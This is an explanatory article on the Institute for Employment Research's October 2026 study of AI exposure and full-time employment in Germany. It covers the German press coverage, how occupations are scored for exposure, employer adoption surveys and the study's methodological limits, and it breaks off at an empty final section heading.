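# The October 2026 IAB study on AI and employment in Germany

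## The study and the question it addressed

On 13 October 2026 the Institute for Employment Research (Institut für Arbeitsmarkt- und Berufsforschung, IAB) in Nuremberg said it saw no general slump in employment in the German occupations most open to artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2022, full-time employment had developed better in those occupations than in the rest. Among workers aged 20 to 29, however, full-time employment fell 1.2 percentage points more in those occupations than in the others. The IAB found a slightly negative link between AI and employment in this age group, which was not statistically significant but grew stronger over time.

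The institute announced these results in a press release titled *KI bisher kein Jobkiller, aber Berufseinsteiger zunehmend betroffen* (2026), or "AI so far no job killer, but career starters increasingly affected". The German term *KI-Betroffenheit*, literally "being affected by AI", sounds as if AI had already changed the work in question. "AI exposure" is a safer English term, meaning how far AI could do or change the tasks of an occupation, whether or not anyone there uses it. The 1.2 points are an employment gap, calculated as employment growth in exposed occupations minus growth in less exposed ones. The gap is negative for the youngest group. A link is statistically significant if it would be unlikely to arise by chance when no real link exists.

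The IAB is the research institute of the Federal Employment Agency (Bundesagentur für Arbeit), the public body that places jobseekers in work and pays unemployment benefit. It houses the agency's research data centre and runs large surveys, including the annual IAB Establishment Panel of German employers. Policymakers use its work. In November, the institute noted in *Zur Entwicklung des deutschen Arbeitsmarkts, der Arbeitskräfteallokation und den Auswirkungen der KI* (2026) that it had supplied expertise on the labour market and the effects of AI for the annual report of the German Council of Economic Experts, which advises the federal government.

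The study is an article of about eleven minutes' reading, published in the institute's online magazine IAB-Forum on the same morning as the press release. *KI als Jobkiller für Berufseinsteiger?* (2026) asks whether AI is a job killer for career starters, and the subtitle gives the answer, "Entwarnung mit Vorbehalt", or roughly "all-clear, with reservations".

Three IAB researchers commented on the results in the press release. Oliver Schlenker said that the weak economy had done most to lower young people's employment and that AI had probably played a minor part. Michele Dinelli emphasized manufacturing and occupations that do not usually require a degree, rather than the young university graduates who dominate the public debate. Melanie Arntz, the institute's vice-director, said that higher AI exposure need not mean weaker employment, but that AI was developing so fast that researchers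 should keep watching it beyond 2025.

### Generative AI in a stagnant economy

Generative AI is software trained on very large amounts of existing material to produce text, images or program code on request. It reached a mass audience in November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Because it can draft letters, summarise documents and write simple programs, it can affect office work that earlier automation largely did not.

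AI spread quickly, though unevenly. Egger's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Arbeitsmarkt* cites a speech by Mathias Cormann, secretary-general of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, in which he said that the share of firms using AI rose from 9% in 2023 to 20% in 2025. The share was 52% among large firms and about 17% among small ones. Individuals adopted AI faster than companies did. By the same account, 37% of people in OECD countries use generative AI, as do 68% of those aged 16 to 24.

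For Germany, the best figures come from the IAB's own Establishment Panel. In 2025, 24% of establishments used generative AI, another 9% planned to, and the other 67% did neither, according to *Künstliche Intelligenz und Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), a briefing from the Halle economic research institute IWH. These figures matter for interpreting the October study because a large effect on national employment by 2025 would have been surprising if two thirds of employers had no plans for the technology. The share of establishments using generative AI probably understates the share of workers it had reached, since larger, more productive and younger firms adopt new technologies most, according to the IWH, and one large firm employs as many people as dozens of small ones.

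Concern about AI's effect on jobs centred on young workers well before October. A common argument is that beginners do the routine drafting, checking and looking-up that generative AI does well, while their older colleagues have experience that the software lacks. If so, a firm could save money by hiring fewer beginners, without dismissing anybody. On 10 September the news channel n-tv published Lohner's (2026) interview with Schlenker, *Wie stark KI Berufseinsteiger unter Druck setzt*, under the tag "Lost generation?". Lohner asked him how young employees could keep up with a technology that might compete with them, and why they should nevertheless not panic. The IAB study's qualified all-clear did not end the concern. Four weeks later, the ifo Institut's *Frühindikator zeigt starke Wirkung von KI auf Berufschancen von Einsteigern* (2026) reported falling employment among young career starters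 in occupations highly exposed to AI.

The question is hard to answer because Germany's economy stopped growing at almost the same time as ChatGPT appeared. Any fall in young people's employment after 2022 therefore has at least two possible causes.

The official growth figures need some care because statisticians revised them in mid-2026. A chart from the Thüringer Landesamt für Statistik (2026), the statistical office of the state of Thuringia, shows the national figures as they stood early that year: price-adjusted gross domestic product (GDP) grew by 1.8% in 2022, shrank by 0.9% in 2023 and by 0.5% in 2024, and grew by 0.2% in 2025. Those figures are consistent with the "two years of recession" that Ruth Brand, president of the Federal Statistical Office (Destatis), described in Destatis' *Press release No. 017 of 15 January 2026* (2026).

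In its annual revision in July, Destatis, the federal statistical office, changed its growth figures for the past four years. According to *Press release No. 269 of 30 July 2026* (2026), growth was 0.1 points higher in 2022 and 0.1 points lower in 2023 than previously reported, which makes about 1.9% and minus 1.0%. New data on the structure of businesses lifted the 2024 figure from minus 0.5% to 0.0%, according to *VolkswirtschaftKompakt Ausgabe 9 2026* (2026), a bulletin from the BVR, the association of German cooperative banks. The revised figures show one year of contraction and one of standstill instead of two years of recession. "Stagnation" is therefore a fairer word for the period, though the economy still had almost no growth in the three years after 2022.

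Brand said in January that exports fell in 2025 because of higher US tariffs, a stronger euro and more competition from China, and that firms invested less in machinery and buildings than the year before. These causes of weak growth had little to do with software. Households and the government spent more, which kept overall growth just above zero.

The German economy improved for a while in 2026. Destatis first estimated that second-quarter GDP was 0.9% higher than a year earlier. Its *Press release No. 303 of 25 August 2026* (2026) then raised the quarter's growth by 0.1 percentage points and attributed most of the growth to exports. The BVR thought German exporters had gained because the supply problems that followed the Iran war hit their Asian competitors harder. It also noted that the recovery was narrow, with consumption subdued and private investment falling.

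By autumn the recovery had lost speed. Destatis' *Bruttoinlandsprodukt im 3. Quartal 2026 um 0,2 % höher als im Vorquartal* (2026) gave the first estimate for the third quarter, and on 25 November the office cut it to 0.1%. Exports fell by 1% on the quarter and manufacturing output slipped, according to an agency report in watson's *Deutsche Wirtschaft wächst etwas weniger als erwartet* (2026). The federal government, the European Commission, the International Monetary Fund and the Council of Economic Experts all still expected growth of 1.3% for 2026 as a whole. (The same report has the economy shrinking in both 2023 and 2024, which was true only before the July revision.)

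The labour market weakened later than output did, and in a different pattern. Home of Welding's *Wirtschaftliche Lage in Deutschland* (2026), a trade site's copy of a table drawn from official data, gives the changes on the year before:

| Period | People in work | Registered unemployed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 (whole year) | −9,000 | +161,000 |
| April 2026 | −189,000 | +77,000 |
| May 2026 | −177,000 | +31,000 |

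In 2025 the number of people in work hardly changed while unemployment rose. By the spring of 2026, far fewer people were in work than a year earlier, but unemployment had risen only slightly. Most of the decline in employment must therefore reflect people who left the labour market or never entered it. The most likely reason is that large age groups are retiring.

Output was growing in those same months, which raised the suspicion that AI was replacing workers. An ageing workforce and an export-driven recovery could also produce more output from fewer workers, without any AI. National figures are not enough to distinguish these explanations, so the IAB compared occupations instead. The study's results cover 2022 to 2025 and therefore exclude the sharp drop of spring 2026.

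### One study, several headlines

The press release went out at 9:56 a.m. on 13 October, and the news agency dpa sent out a short report about forty minutes later. The Ostfriesen-Zeitung printed the report in full as *Studie: KI lässt Beschäftigung noch nicht schrumpfen* ("Study: AI is not yet shrinking employment", 2026), and the Rhein-Zeitung (2026) ran the same headline and opening.

That afternoon n-tv reported on the same study but led with the result for the youngest workers, whereas dpa had led with the result for workers as a whole. The n-tv headline, *Studie liefert Hinweise auf erschwerten Berufseinstieg durch KI* (ntv, 2026), translates as "Study provides indications that AI is making career entry harder", and the editors set the words "Warning sign for younger people" above it. A reader who saw both headlines could easily have thought they were about two studies with opposite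 results.

dpa's headline is the closer of the two to the evidence. The IAB did find that exposed occupations had done better overall, and dpa claimed little more than that. But the text of dpa's report left out important context. It gave the employment gaps for all three age groups, including the 1.2 points for the under-30s, and the warning about manufacturing and non-graduate occupations. It did not mention the weak economy or that the link for young workers was not statistically significant. Both facts were in the press release dpa was working from, where Schlenker gave the weak economy as the main explanation for young people's losses. Without them, the figure for the under-30s looks like a small but established effect of AI.

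dpa also hardened the warning. Where the IAB wrote of a "possible" AI warning signal in manufacturing and in non-graduate occupations, dpa's version was that the researchers saw dangers from AI there. And it described the young as losing ground above all where the influence of AI "is already high". That confuses exposure with use. An occupation can rank high on exposure before a single employer in it has bought the software.

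n-tv was careful to write of "indications", but "durch KI" ("through AI") names a cause, and the IAB had reported only a link. n-tv's opening lines go further still. They take over dpa's statement that labour market data do not yet bear out people's fears for their jobs, and add "at least for most age groups". This implies that for the remaining group the data do bear them out. They do not, since a link that chance alone could explain is no proof of anything, even one that has been getting stronger.

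A few minutes after n-tv, its sister channel RTL published the same opening lines under a headline without the hedge. The headline of *Berufseinstieg erschwert* (2026) continues "KI trifft junge Menschen in Deutschland" ("AI hits young people in Germany"). The financial newswire Dow Jones stayed close to the institute's wording in *IAB: KI bisher kein Jobkiller - aber Berufseinsteiger betroffen* (2026) ("IAB: AI not a job killer so far, but career starters affected"). It kept both parts of the finding but omitted the word "increasingly".

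At least one foreign report did mention the weak economy in its opening lines. In Turkey, Haberler's *Almanya'da yapay zekanın etkili olduğu mesleklerde 20-29 yaş istihdamı 1,2 puan düştü* (2026) said that the researchers blamed the stagnant economy above all for the decline among the young. But it wrongly reported that the full-time employment of people in their twenties had fallen by 1.2 points. The IAB's figure is the difference between two groups of occupations, and it doesn't show how far employment fell in either.

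The IAB is partly to blame for the confusion. Its press release described a "Zusammenhang" (link), but the two-sentence summary on the study's page calls the same result an "Effekt" (effect). The IAB's headline also said that career starters were "increasingly affected", without mentioning that the result was not statistically significant. "Career starters" is also a loose term for the people in the data, who were full-time workers aged 20 to 29. A 28-year-old who finished an apprenticeship at 20 has been in the trade for eight years. A fall in the number of such workers can mean that firms are hiring fewer beginners, but it can also mean that people who already had jobs left them or went part-time.

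## AI exposure: how occupations are sorted

The employment gap is a difference between two groups of occupations, so it depends on how the occupations are sorted. There is no official list of occupations exposed to AI, so researchers have to score each occupation, rank them and choose a cutoff.

### From tasks to a score

Most scores start from tasks, because software rarely takes over a whole occupation at once. *KI und der Schweizer Arbeitsmarkt* (Klaeui and Siegenthaler, 2025) describes one widely used score. Researchers split each occupation into its tasks and ask whether a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could halve the time each task takes without lowering the quality of the work. They then combine the answers into one index for the occupation. The ratings come from "GPTs are GPTs", which Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors published in the journal *Science* in 2024. Both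 people and the language model GPT-4 rated the tasks.

The table below shows the calculation for an insurance clerk and an electrician, using invented tasks, time shares and ratings. A task gets 1 if a language model alone could halve the time it takes, 0.5 if doing so would require extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise.

| Occupation | Task | Share of working time | Rating | Share × rating |
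| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insurance clerk | Write to customers | 40% | 1 | 0.40 |
| Insurance clerk | Check claims against policies | 40% | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Insurance clerk | Inspect damage on site | 20% | 0 | 0.00 |
| Electrician | Install and repair wiring | 70% | 0 | 0.00 |
| Electrician | Trace faults from circuit diagrams | 20% | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Electrician | Write quotes and invoices | 10% | 1 | 0.10 |

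Adding up the last column gives the clerk a score of 0.60 and the electrician 0.20. The scores differ only because of the weights. If every task counted equally, both occupations would score 0.5, since each has one task rated 1, one rated 0.5 and one rated 0. The electrician spends little time writing invoices, so that task adds little to the score.

Researchers still have to choose a cut-off for the ranking. They can call the top half of occupations exposed, or the top quarter, or everything above a fixed score. Any cut-off is a little arbitrary. If a study ranks 300 occupations and splits them in the middle, numbers 150 and 151 fall into different groups although their scores may hardly differ. The ratings also become outdated, because AI can now do things that it could not do when the raters made them.

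### The measure behind the October study

In its press release, the IAB compared occupations with high AI exposure to those with lower exposure, but did not name the measure or the cut-off it used. It said that occupations that do not usually require a degree are less exposed on average than those that do. Almost any score based on language models would probably show the same pattern, so this does little to identify which one the IAB used.

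Friedrich and Kagerl (2026), also at the institute, used the Eloundou ratings in *Jeder vierte Betrieb nutzt mittlerweile generative KI* ("one in four establishments now uses generative AI") to measure how many of an employer's staff work in exposed occupations. But they were analysing a survey of employers, and IAB's *All publications on the topic "Arbeitsmarkt und künstliche Intelligenz"* lists different authors for the October study, Arntz, Dinelli and Schlenker, who may not have used the same ratings.

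The cut-off probably matters more for the result on young workers than for the results on older workers. Among workers over 30, the employment gap was about five or six points in favour of exposed occupations, and moving a few middle-ranking occupations across the cut-off would be unlikely to reverse it. The gap among young workers was 1.2 points, which the same change could shift much more easily.

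### Other ways to rank occupations

Instead of rating tasks, some researchers list the abilities an occupation requires, such as reading comprehension or a steady hand, and check how well AI performs on each. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Arbeit in Europa* (Riepe 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Paderborn, takes this kind of skills-based approach to European occupations. Matching abilities makes very different jobs easier to compare, but it doesn't account for what people use the abilities for. Surgeons, for example, need a good memory and sound reasoning, which raise their score even though chatbots can't perform surgery.

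Exposure can also be estimated from patents. *Auswirkungen von KI auf den Arbeitsmarkt*, a set of IAB slides (Stops 2025), presents a method by the economist Michael Webb, who compared the wording of patents with descriptions of job tasks. If many AI patents describe something that people in an occupation do, that occupation counts as exposed. With this method, researchers don't have to rate thousands of tasks by hand. However, patents describe what inventors hope to sell, and plenty of patented technology never reaches a workplace.

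The IAB also has its own measure, the substitution potential (*Substituierbarkeitspotenzial*), which is the share of an occupation's typical tasks that computers or computer-controlled machines could already do. Anyone can look up an occupation on the institute's Job-Futuromat website. *Beschäftigungseffekte der Digitalisierung und KI* (2025), from IBE, an employment research institute in Ludwigshafen, quotes values for IT occupations that range from 36% for IT managers to 86% for IT systems electronics technicians. The measure covers industrial robots and ordinary software as well as AI, which helps to explain why technicians, who install and repair equipment, score so much higher than managers. A score for language models alone would narrow the difference and might well reverse it, because managers spend much of their time writing and planning. Two studies of "exposed" occupations could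 therefore be describing rather different groups of workers.

All these measures describe what technology could do. *KI und der Arbeitsmarkt* (2023), a review by IW, an employer-funded economic institute in Cologne, presents such scores alongside evidence from job advertisements and surveys of firms that use AI. Stops, for instance, counted advertisements on the Federal Employment Agency's job board between 2019 and 2023 that asked for at least one AI skill. Such advertisements show that an employer is spending money on AI, but they miss offices that use a free chatbot without hiring a specialist.

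AI companies' records of what people ask their models to do are another source of evidence. Researchers can match these conversations to occupational tasks to see which tasks people use AI for. A ranking of occupations based on these records changes as people find new uses, whereas an expert rating stays the same until someone repeats it. But one company's records leave out people who use only competitors' models, and it is often hard to tell from a conversation whether the user was at work or which country they were in.

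### Exposure, use and displacement

According to Egger, Daniel Rock of the Wharton School, one of Eloundou's co-authors, said that exposure means only that tasks could change, and does not imply that AI automates an activity or helps people do it better. Writing, programming and analysis, which people do in their heads and on a screen, are the most exposed.

An exposed occupation can lose work, gain work or stay much the same. Pizzinelli and colleagues (2023), cited in the IWH briefing, argued that the outcome depends on whether AI complements human work in the occupation. Displacement, in which people lose work because a machine takes over their tasks, happens only if somebody uses the technology and demand for the human part of the work then falls.

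Translators rank near the top of any task-based score because language models can translate text. The models are also easy to use, since all they require is a browser. Whether translators are displaced depends on their customers. If customers run manuals and product descriptions through software and pay a person only to check the result, each page takes less human time, and translators lose work unless the number of pages grows enough to make up for it. Courts and registry offices still want a sworn translator's stamp. Many translators are self-employed and lose orders before they lose a job, which a count of employees would not show.

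Software developers are similarly exposed, and their industry is the heaviest user of AI in Germany, but it is harder to predict whether using AI will displace them. If a developer finishes a program in half the time, software becomes cheaper and customers may order more of it. A firm could also keep its output constant and hire fewer beginners. Employment data is needed to tell these outcomes apart, because exposure scores and surveys of AI use would look the same in both cases.

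Nurses have a low exposure score because they spend most of a shift washing and lifting patients, giving them medication and monitoring their condition. Friedrich and Kagerl suggest that generative AI could still relieve medical staff of documentation, but add that it is not settled who is liable for the software's errors. German hospitals are short of nurses, so time saved on paperwork would probably go to patient care rather than lead to job cuts. Nursing would be among the less exposed occupations in a comparison like the IAB's, even though some nurses would use AI every day.

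### How far German employers use generative AI

The figures on use by employers come from the IAB Establishment Panel, a representative survey of about 15,000 establishments a year, in all industries and of all sizes, with at least one employee who pays social insurance contributions. An establishment is a single workplace, so one company can have several. The survey has run since 1993 in western Germany and since 1996 in the east, but the IAB asked about generative AI for the first time in 2025, between 1 July and 2 November. Friedrich and Kagerl report the answers, which they scaled up to represent all establishments:

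| Establishments | Use it | Plan to | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 24% | 9% | 67% |
| 1–9 employees | 21% | 7% | 72% |
| 200 or more employees | 48% | 19% | 32% |
| Information and communication | 59% | 12% | 30% |
| Finance and insurance | 50% | 13% | 37% |
| Manufacturing | 21% | 10% | 69% |
| Health care | 15% | 10% | 75% |
| Construction | 14% | 8% | 78% |

Establishments in the panel that use generative AI also reported when they had started, which gives a rough trend. Hardly any establishments used it in 2022, 5% did in 2023, and almost 25% did in 2025. Respondents gave the start dates from memory, so the early figures are less reliable than the one for 2025. The level itself looks sound, since a separate survey by the European Investment Bank found that 28% of German firms with 5 to 249 employees used generative AI, compared with 27% in the panel for the same size range.

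Much of this use is shallow. Nine in ten user establishments rely on generally available tools, 16% have bought a model and trained it further on their own data, and 6% develop their own. Only 45% had spent any money on generative AI in the previous financial year.

Exposure predicts AI use, but only loosely. IAB's *Fast 90 Prozent der Betriebe ohne KI-Nutzung sehen keine Anwendungsmöglichkeiten* (2026) groups establishments by how much AI could speed up their staff's tasks. In late 2025, 41% of establishments in the group with the most potential used AI, compared with 13% in the group with the least. When the IAB asked non-users why they did not use AI, 88% said they saw no suitable application. The share was only slightly lower among non-users with the most potential (85%) than among those with the least (91%). Either the exposure scores overstate what AI can do in a real workplace, or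 many employers have not noticed what it could do in theirs. Christian Kagerl, who carried out the study, leans towards the second explanation and thinks some of the potential remains unused.

Around a third of non-users cited missing knowledge as a reason, and about as many cited a lack of skilled staff, incompatible IT systems or poor data. Manufacturers mentioned these technical and organisational obstacles much more often than service firms did. The October study's possible warning signal for young workers was also in manufacturing, where four in five establishments were not using generative AI in 2025.

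The establishments in the panel that use AI employ almost 40% of all workers who pay social insurance contributions. Not everyone there uses it, but some employees elsewhere use it without telling their employer, so Friedrich and Kagerl treat their figures as a lower bound. They cite Bick and colleagues (2026), who found that 31% of German employees used AI at work in 2025.

IAB's *Künstliche Intelligenz wird produktiver eingeschätzt, wenn sie in Betriebsabläufe integriert ist* (2026) reports a far higher figure for the year before. Of about 9,400 employees surveyed in 2024, two thirds said they occasionally used AI at work, but only 30% of those users, or about one employee in five, called their use regular. One in five employees used an application that their employer had introduced, and they used AI more regularly and reported larger productivity gains than those who had found a tool themselves.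 DIW Berlin's *KI-Nutzung am Arbeitsplatz noch eher gering* (2026) concludes from a large household survey in 2025 that AI use at work was "still rather low".

AI use also varies between people. Slides by the BIBB, the federal institute for vocational training, show that younger, better qualified and male employees are more likely to be steady or increasingly intensive users. Rock reports that in many companies roughly a tenth of the workforce accounts for most of the use and most of the productivity gains. The young workers in the IAB's comparison are thus the age group whose jobs people worry about most, and they also belong to a group that uses AI readily.

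AI use has kept growing since the panel's 2025 survey. *KI in Unternehmen* (Engels and Scheufen 2026) puts the share of firms using AI at six in ten, up from just under four in ten in 2024. That figure covers only industry and related services and counts AI of every kind, so it is not directly comparable with the panel's 24%.

### What low use does to the comparison

An exposure score depends on the tasks of an occupation, not on how any particular employer is doing. This avoids part of the problem with comparing employers that use AI with employers that do not, which is that employers choose whether to use it. Friedrich and Kagerl found generative AI more often in establishments that are large, young, export goods, employ many highly qualified people or are in a big city. Such establishments may have been growing anyway. Friedrich and Kagerl measured these characteristics as of mid-2022,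 before ChatGPT, so that AI could not already have altered them. They still warned that an unobserved factor, such as management quality, might be linked both to the use of AI and to characteristics such as an establishment's size.

But this approach dilutes the effect. The same thing happens in drug trials when some patients never take their pills, because averaging over everyone who was prescribed the drug makes it look weaker than it is. The IAB's figures of 41% and 13% give a rough estimate of the dilution. This assumes that using AI lowers an establishment's employment of young workers by 5%, that AI has no effect anywhere else, and that all establishments are the same size. Employment would then fall by 0.41 × 5 = 2.05% in the group with the most AI potential and by 0.13 × 5 = 0.65% in the group with the least. The gap would be 1.4 percentage points, just over a quarter of the effect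 on the establishments that use AI.

At the 2023 adoption rate, the same effect would produce a gap of only about 0.3 points, assuming AI use was as unevenly spread then. Ordinary fluctuations in employment could easily hide a gap of that size. The lack of a statistically significant link up to 2025 is therefore weak evidence that AI does not harm young workers where employers use it. It is better evidence that AI had not yet done much harm in total, which is what matters for the labour market as a whole.

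By the same calculation in reverse, a gap of 1.2 points would correspond to a loss of about 4% in the establishments that use AI, but only if AI had caused the entire gap, and the IAB thinks the weak economy contributed more. Timing gives a partial check. A large fall in exposed occupations as early as 2023, when one establishment in twenty used generative AI, would point to another cause. If AI were responsible, the link should grow as use spreads, although the economy was also weak over the same years.

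The calculation leaves out effects that can occur even if the employer does not use AI. A firm may put off hiring a trainee because it expects to buy AI software next year. A translation agency can lose orders because its customers have started using AI, even if nobody at the agency has used it. An exposure score can reflect that loss, whereas a survey would record the agency as a non-user.

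## Employment growth in exposed and less exposed occupations

The IAB sorted occupations by AI exposure, then compared how the number of full-time workers in each group had changed since 2022. This comparison is simple to calculate but much harder to interpret as evidence of AI's effect on employment.

### Data, period and age groups

The IAB reported results for people aged 20 to 29, 30 to 39 and 40 to 64. The comparison runs from 2022 to 2025.

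The institute did not name its data source in the press release. The most likely source is the notifications that German employers must file with the social insurance system for each employee. These give the worker's age and occupation and whether the job is full-time or part-time, but not the number of hours. That would explain why the IAB counted full-time workers instead of adding up hours. It would also mean that the count leaves out most self-employed people and career civil servants, who don't pay into the system. The IAB did not say in the press release whether apprentices count as full-time workers, which could matter for the youngest group.

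### The employment gap by age

If N is the number of full-time workers of a given age in a group of occupations, then:

growth in % = 100 × (N in 2025 − N in 2022) / N in 2022

employment gap = growth in exposed occupations − growth in less exposed occupations

A positive gap means that exposed occupations did better. The results were:

| Age | Employment gap since 2022, in percentage points | Average per year |
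| --- | --- | --- |
| 20–29 | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| 30–39 | almost +6 | almost +2 |
| 40–64 | about +5 | about +1.7 |

Exposed occupations can do better overall than less exposed ones even if they do worse among workers under 30, because these workers are a minority of the workforce. Suppose that in both groups of occupations, 20% of full-time workers are under 30, 25% are in their thirties and 55% are older. The overall gap is then 0.20 × (−1.2) + 0.25 × 6 + 0.55 × 5, or about +4 points. Without the gap among workers under 30, it would be only about a quarter of a point higher.

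For the two older age groups, the IAB's press release gives only the difference in employment growth between exposed and less exposed occupations, which does not show whether employment grew in either. A gap of +6 percentage points could mean growth of 4% against a fall of 2%, or a fall of 1% against a fall of 7%.

The IAB's press release gives a difference of 1.2 percentage points for young people. *KI und Berufseinstieg*, a November 2026 article in the German IT management magazine *manage it*, cites the study for a fall in full-time employment among people aged 20 to 29 of 3.8% in exposed occupations and 2.6% in less exposed ones. These rates match the IAB's difference, but that is a weak check, since falls of 6.0% and 4.8% would match it too. The press release also reports a fall of 4.2% among young people in occupations in struggling sectors, which allows a better check. If the magazine's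 rates are right, young full-time employment as a whole fell by between 2.6% and 3.8%, so the struggling sectors did worse than average, as one would expect. With falls of 6.0% and 4.8%, they would have done better than average.

Two invented groups of 100,000 young workers show what these percentages mean in people:

| | Exposed | Less exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full-time workers in 2022 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
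| Change | −3,800 | −2,600 |
| Full-time workers in 2025 | 96,200 | 97,400 |

If the exposed group had shrunk only as fast as the less exposed group, it would have 1,200 more workers. Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would account for just under a third of the exposed group's loss of 3,800 workers. The gap also doesn't depend on the size of the groups. If the less exposed group had started with 300,000 workers, it would have lost 7,800, about twice as many as the exposed group, and the gap would still be −1.2.

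### From the gaps to a claim about AI

The IAB said in its press release that there had been no general slump in employment in exposed occupations. The dpa report in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung opened with a different claim, that according to the institute AI had so far cost no significant number of jobs in Germany. The IAB's sentence describes a group of occupations, whereas dpa's describes what a technology did. To get from one to the other, a reader has to argue roughly as follows:

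1. Since 2022, full-time employment has developed better in exposed occupations than in less exposed ones.
2. If AI destroys jobs, it does so in exposed occupations and leaves employment in the others unchanged.
3. Without AI, both groups would have grown at the same rate.
4. A count of full-time workers picks up the work that AI takes away.
5. Therefore AI has not reduced employment.

The IAB measured the better growth in exposed occupations, but statements 2 to 4 are assumptions, and the conclusion requires all of them. The next table shows how much these assumptions matter. Each row starts with 100,000 full-time workers in each group and ends with an employment gap of +6, about what the IAB found for people in their thirties.

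| What happens after 2022 | Exposed | Less exposed | Effect of AI on total jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI creates 6,000 jobs in exposed occupations | 106,000 | 100,000 | +6,000 |
| Exposed occupations grow by 9% for other reasons, and AI removes 3,000 jobs there | 106,000 | 100,000 | −3,000 |
| Exposed occupations grow by 6% for other reasons, and AI removes 4,000 jobs in each group | 102,000 | 96,000 | −8,000 |
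| 3,000 people move from less exposed to exposed occupations | 103,000 | 97,000 | 0 |

The gap alone cannot tell these cases apart, so the question is how likely each of them is in Germany between 2022 and 2025.

### Losses in both groups

An insurer that replaces some of its clerks with AI software also needs fewer canteen cooks and cleaners. The IAB's comparison uses less exposed occupations, such as cooking and cleaning, to help show how employment develops without AI, but these cooks and cleaners would also lose their jobs because of AI.

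Comparing employment growth in exposed and less exposed occupations shows the difference between the two groups, but not any gain or loss that affects both equally. Economists call this the missing intercept problem. A gain may reach both groups if, for example, AI makes design work cheaper and a machine builder wins more orders and hires more fitters. If the shared effect is a loss, the comparison understates the harm AI does to employment.

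Comparing two groups, as the study does, can't answer this objection, but national totals roughly limit how large a shared loss could have been. The number of people in work hardly changed in 2025, so any large loss across all occupations must have been offset by an equally large gain from another cause. Friedrich and Kagerl found low use of generative AI, which also makes a large shared loss by then unlikely. The objection is sound in principle and will matter more as more employers use AI, but it probably changes little for these years.

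### Moves between occupations

When someone moves from a less exposed occupation to an exposed one, employment falls in the first group and rises in the second. If each group starts with 100,000 workers, 1,000 such moves create a gap of two percentage points between their growth rates without changing total employment.

AI could encourage these moves. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), whose abstract appears in IAB's research bibliography *Veränderungen der Arbeitswelt durch Künstliche Intelligenz*, model how AI can simplify work so that people of different skill levels compete for the same jobs. If a warehouse worker can do an office job with a chatbot's help, the exposed group may grow at the expense of the less exposed one, and AI would widen the gap between them without creating any jobs.

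Moves from exposed to less exposed occupations could explain the entire result for young workers. Suppose each group starts with 100,000 people and would have shrunk by 3.2%, to 96,800. If 600 people then make this move, the groups end up with 96,200 and 97,400, matching the reported falls of 3.8% and 2.6%. All 600 still have jobs. AI might still have harmed them, for example if they wanted office jobs and couldn't find any, but total employment would be the same.

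Ordinary promotions shift the gap only when their rate changes. Every year some skilled workers in their thirties move from the shop floor into planning or purchasing. As long as about the same share moves each year, the number of people in their thirties in each group stays roughly constant, because new people replace those who grow older.

The error can therefore be in either direction, and the IAB's press release contains no figures on moves between occupations. If the institute used social insurance records, it could count these moves, because those records track each person from job to job.

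### Growth before 2022

Exposed occupations may have been growing faster long before ChatGPT. The IWH notes that earlier automation and digitalisation mainly replaced routine tasks, while firms that used a lot of IT wanted more skilled workers. Many skilled desk jobs now rank high on AI exposure. If the old trend continued after 2022, exposed occupations would have grown faster even if AI had no effect.

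How much this matters depends on the size of the earlier trend. If exposed occupations had already been growing two points a year faster than the others, that trend alone would have produced a gap of six points over three years. The gap of almost six points among people in their thirties would then be roughly in line with the trend, and the gap of about five points among older workers would be about a point below it. If the earlier difference was one point a year, both gaps would be two or three points above the trend.

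The same correction could make the result for people in their twenties much worse, or remove it. If their employment had grown two points faster in exposed occupations than in others over the previous three years, the change to −1.2 would be a drop of 3.2 points, well over twice the published gap. If the gap was already −1.2 points before 2022, there would be no change for AI to explain. The −1.2 figure is hard to interpret without knowing which case is closer to the truth.

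The usual check is to compare the gap with the same gap in an earlier period. A period such as 2016 to 2019 would be better than the years just before 2022, when restaurants and shops closed because of the pandemic while many office workers carried on from home. The IAB gave no gap for any earlier period in its press release, so the objection remains unanswered. The error most likely understates any harm from AI, since the long shift towards skilled desk work favoured the exposed group.

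The weak economy violates the same assumption, because it hurt manufacturing, where many production jobs are less exposed to language models. When those jobs disappear, the gap rises even though AI has not helped exposed occupations. For young workers, the IAB looked separately at the links with AI exposure and with the weak economy, but in the press release it did not do this for the older groups.

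The results for workers over 30 rule out a very large loss. If AI had eliminated 10% of the full-time jobs held by people in their thirties in exposed occupations, those occupations would otherwise have had to outgrow the rest by 16 points in three years, or more than five points a year, to produce the observed gap of +6. That is hard to believe in an economy that barely grew. The IAB's own, narrower statement that there was no general slump is therefore well supported, and Clemens Fuest, president of the ifo Institut, also sees no broad job losses from AI so far. The results can't rule out a loss of 1% or 2%, because an ordinary trend could easily hide it.

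### Growing older and smaller birth cohorts

Someone who was 28 in 2022 was 31 in 2025 and had moved from the youngest age group to the middle one, perhaps while staying in the same job. Over three years, new birth years replace three of the ten in the youngest group. The group therefore shrinks if fewer people enter it than leave, even when each person's chance of finding a job stays the same.

Smaller birth cohorts can have a large effect. If three of ten birth years supplied 9,000 full-time workers each instead of 10,000, the total would fall from 100,000 to 97,000, or by 3%, which is similar to the falls of 2.6% and 3.8%. Germany had fewer births in the early 2000s than in the mid-1990s, though immigration has made up some of the difference. The two percentages therefore don't measure how many jobs employers cut.

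The gap is less sensitive to this because smaller birth cohorts reduce both groups, so most of the effect cancels out. It doesn't cancel if people enter the two groups at different ages. Many exposed occupations require a degree, so people often start in their mid-twenties, while people enter many less exposed trades straight from an apprenticeship. If more students stay on for a master's degree, exposed occupations lose full-time workers in their twenties and the trades do not. The gap for the young would then turn negative even if AI had no effect, making AI look more harmful than it is.

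Among older workers, the error is probably in the opposite direction. Part of the gain among people in their thirties may reflect an earlier hiring boom, since some graduates hired into exposed occupations in 2019 were still under 30 in 2022 but over 30 by 2025. In the group aged 40 to 64, large birth cohorts are now passing 65. If manual occupations have more of these workers than office occupations do, the less exposed group shrinks faster and the gap rises.

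The IAB's split by age solves part of the problem, because baby boomers' retirements don't affect the figures for young workers. To solve the rest, the institute would have to follow people born in the same years over time or compare the share of each birth cohort working in exposed occupations, but its press release includes neither analysis.

### What a count of full-time workers misses

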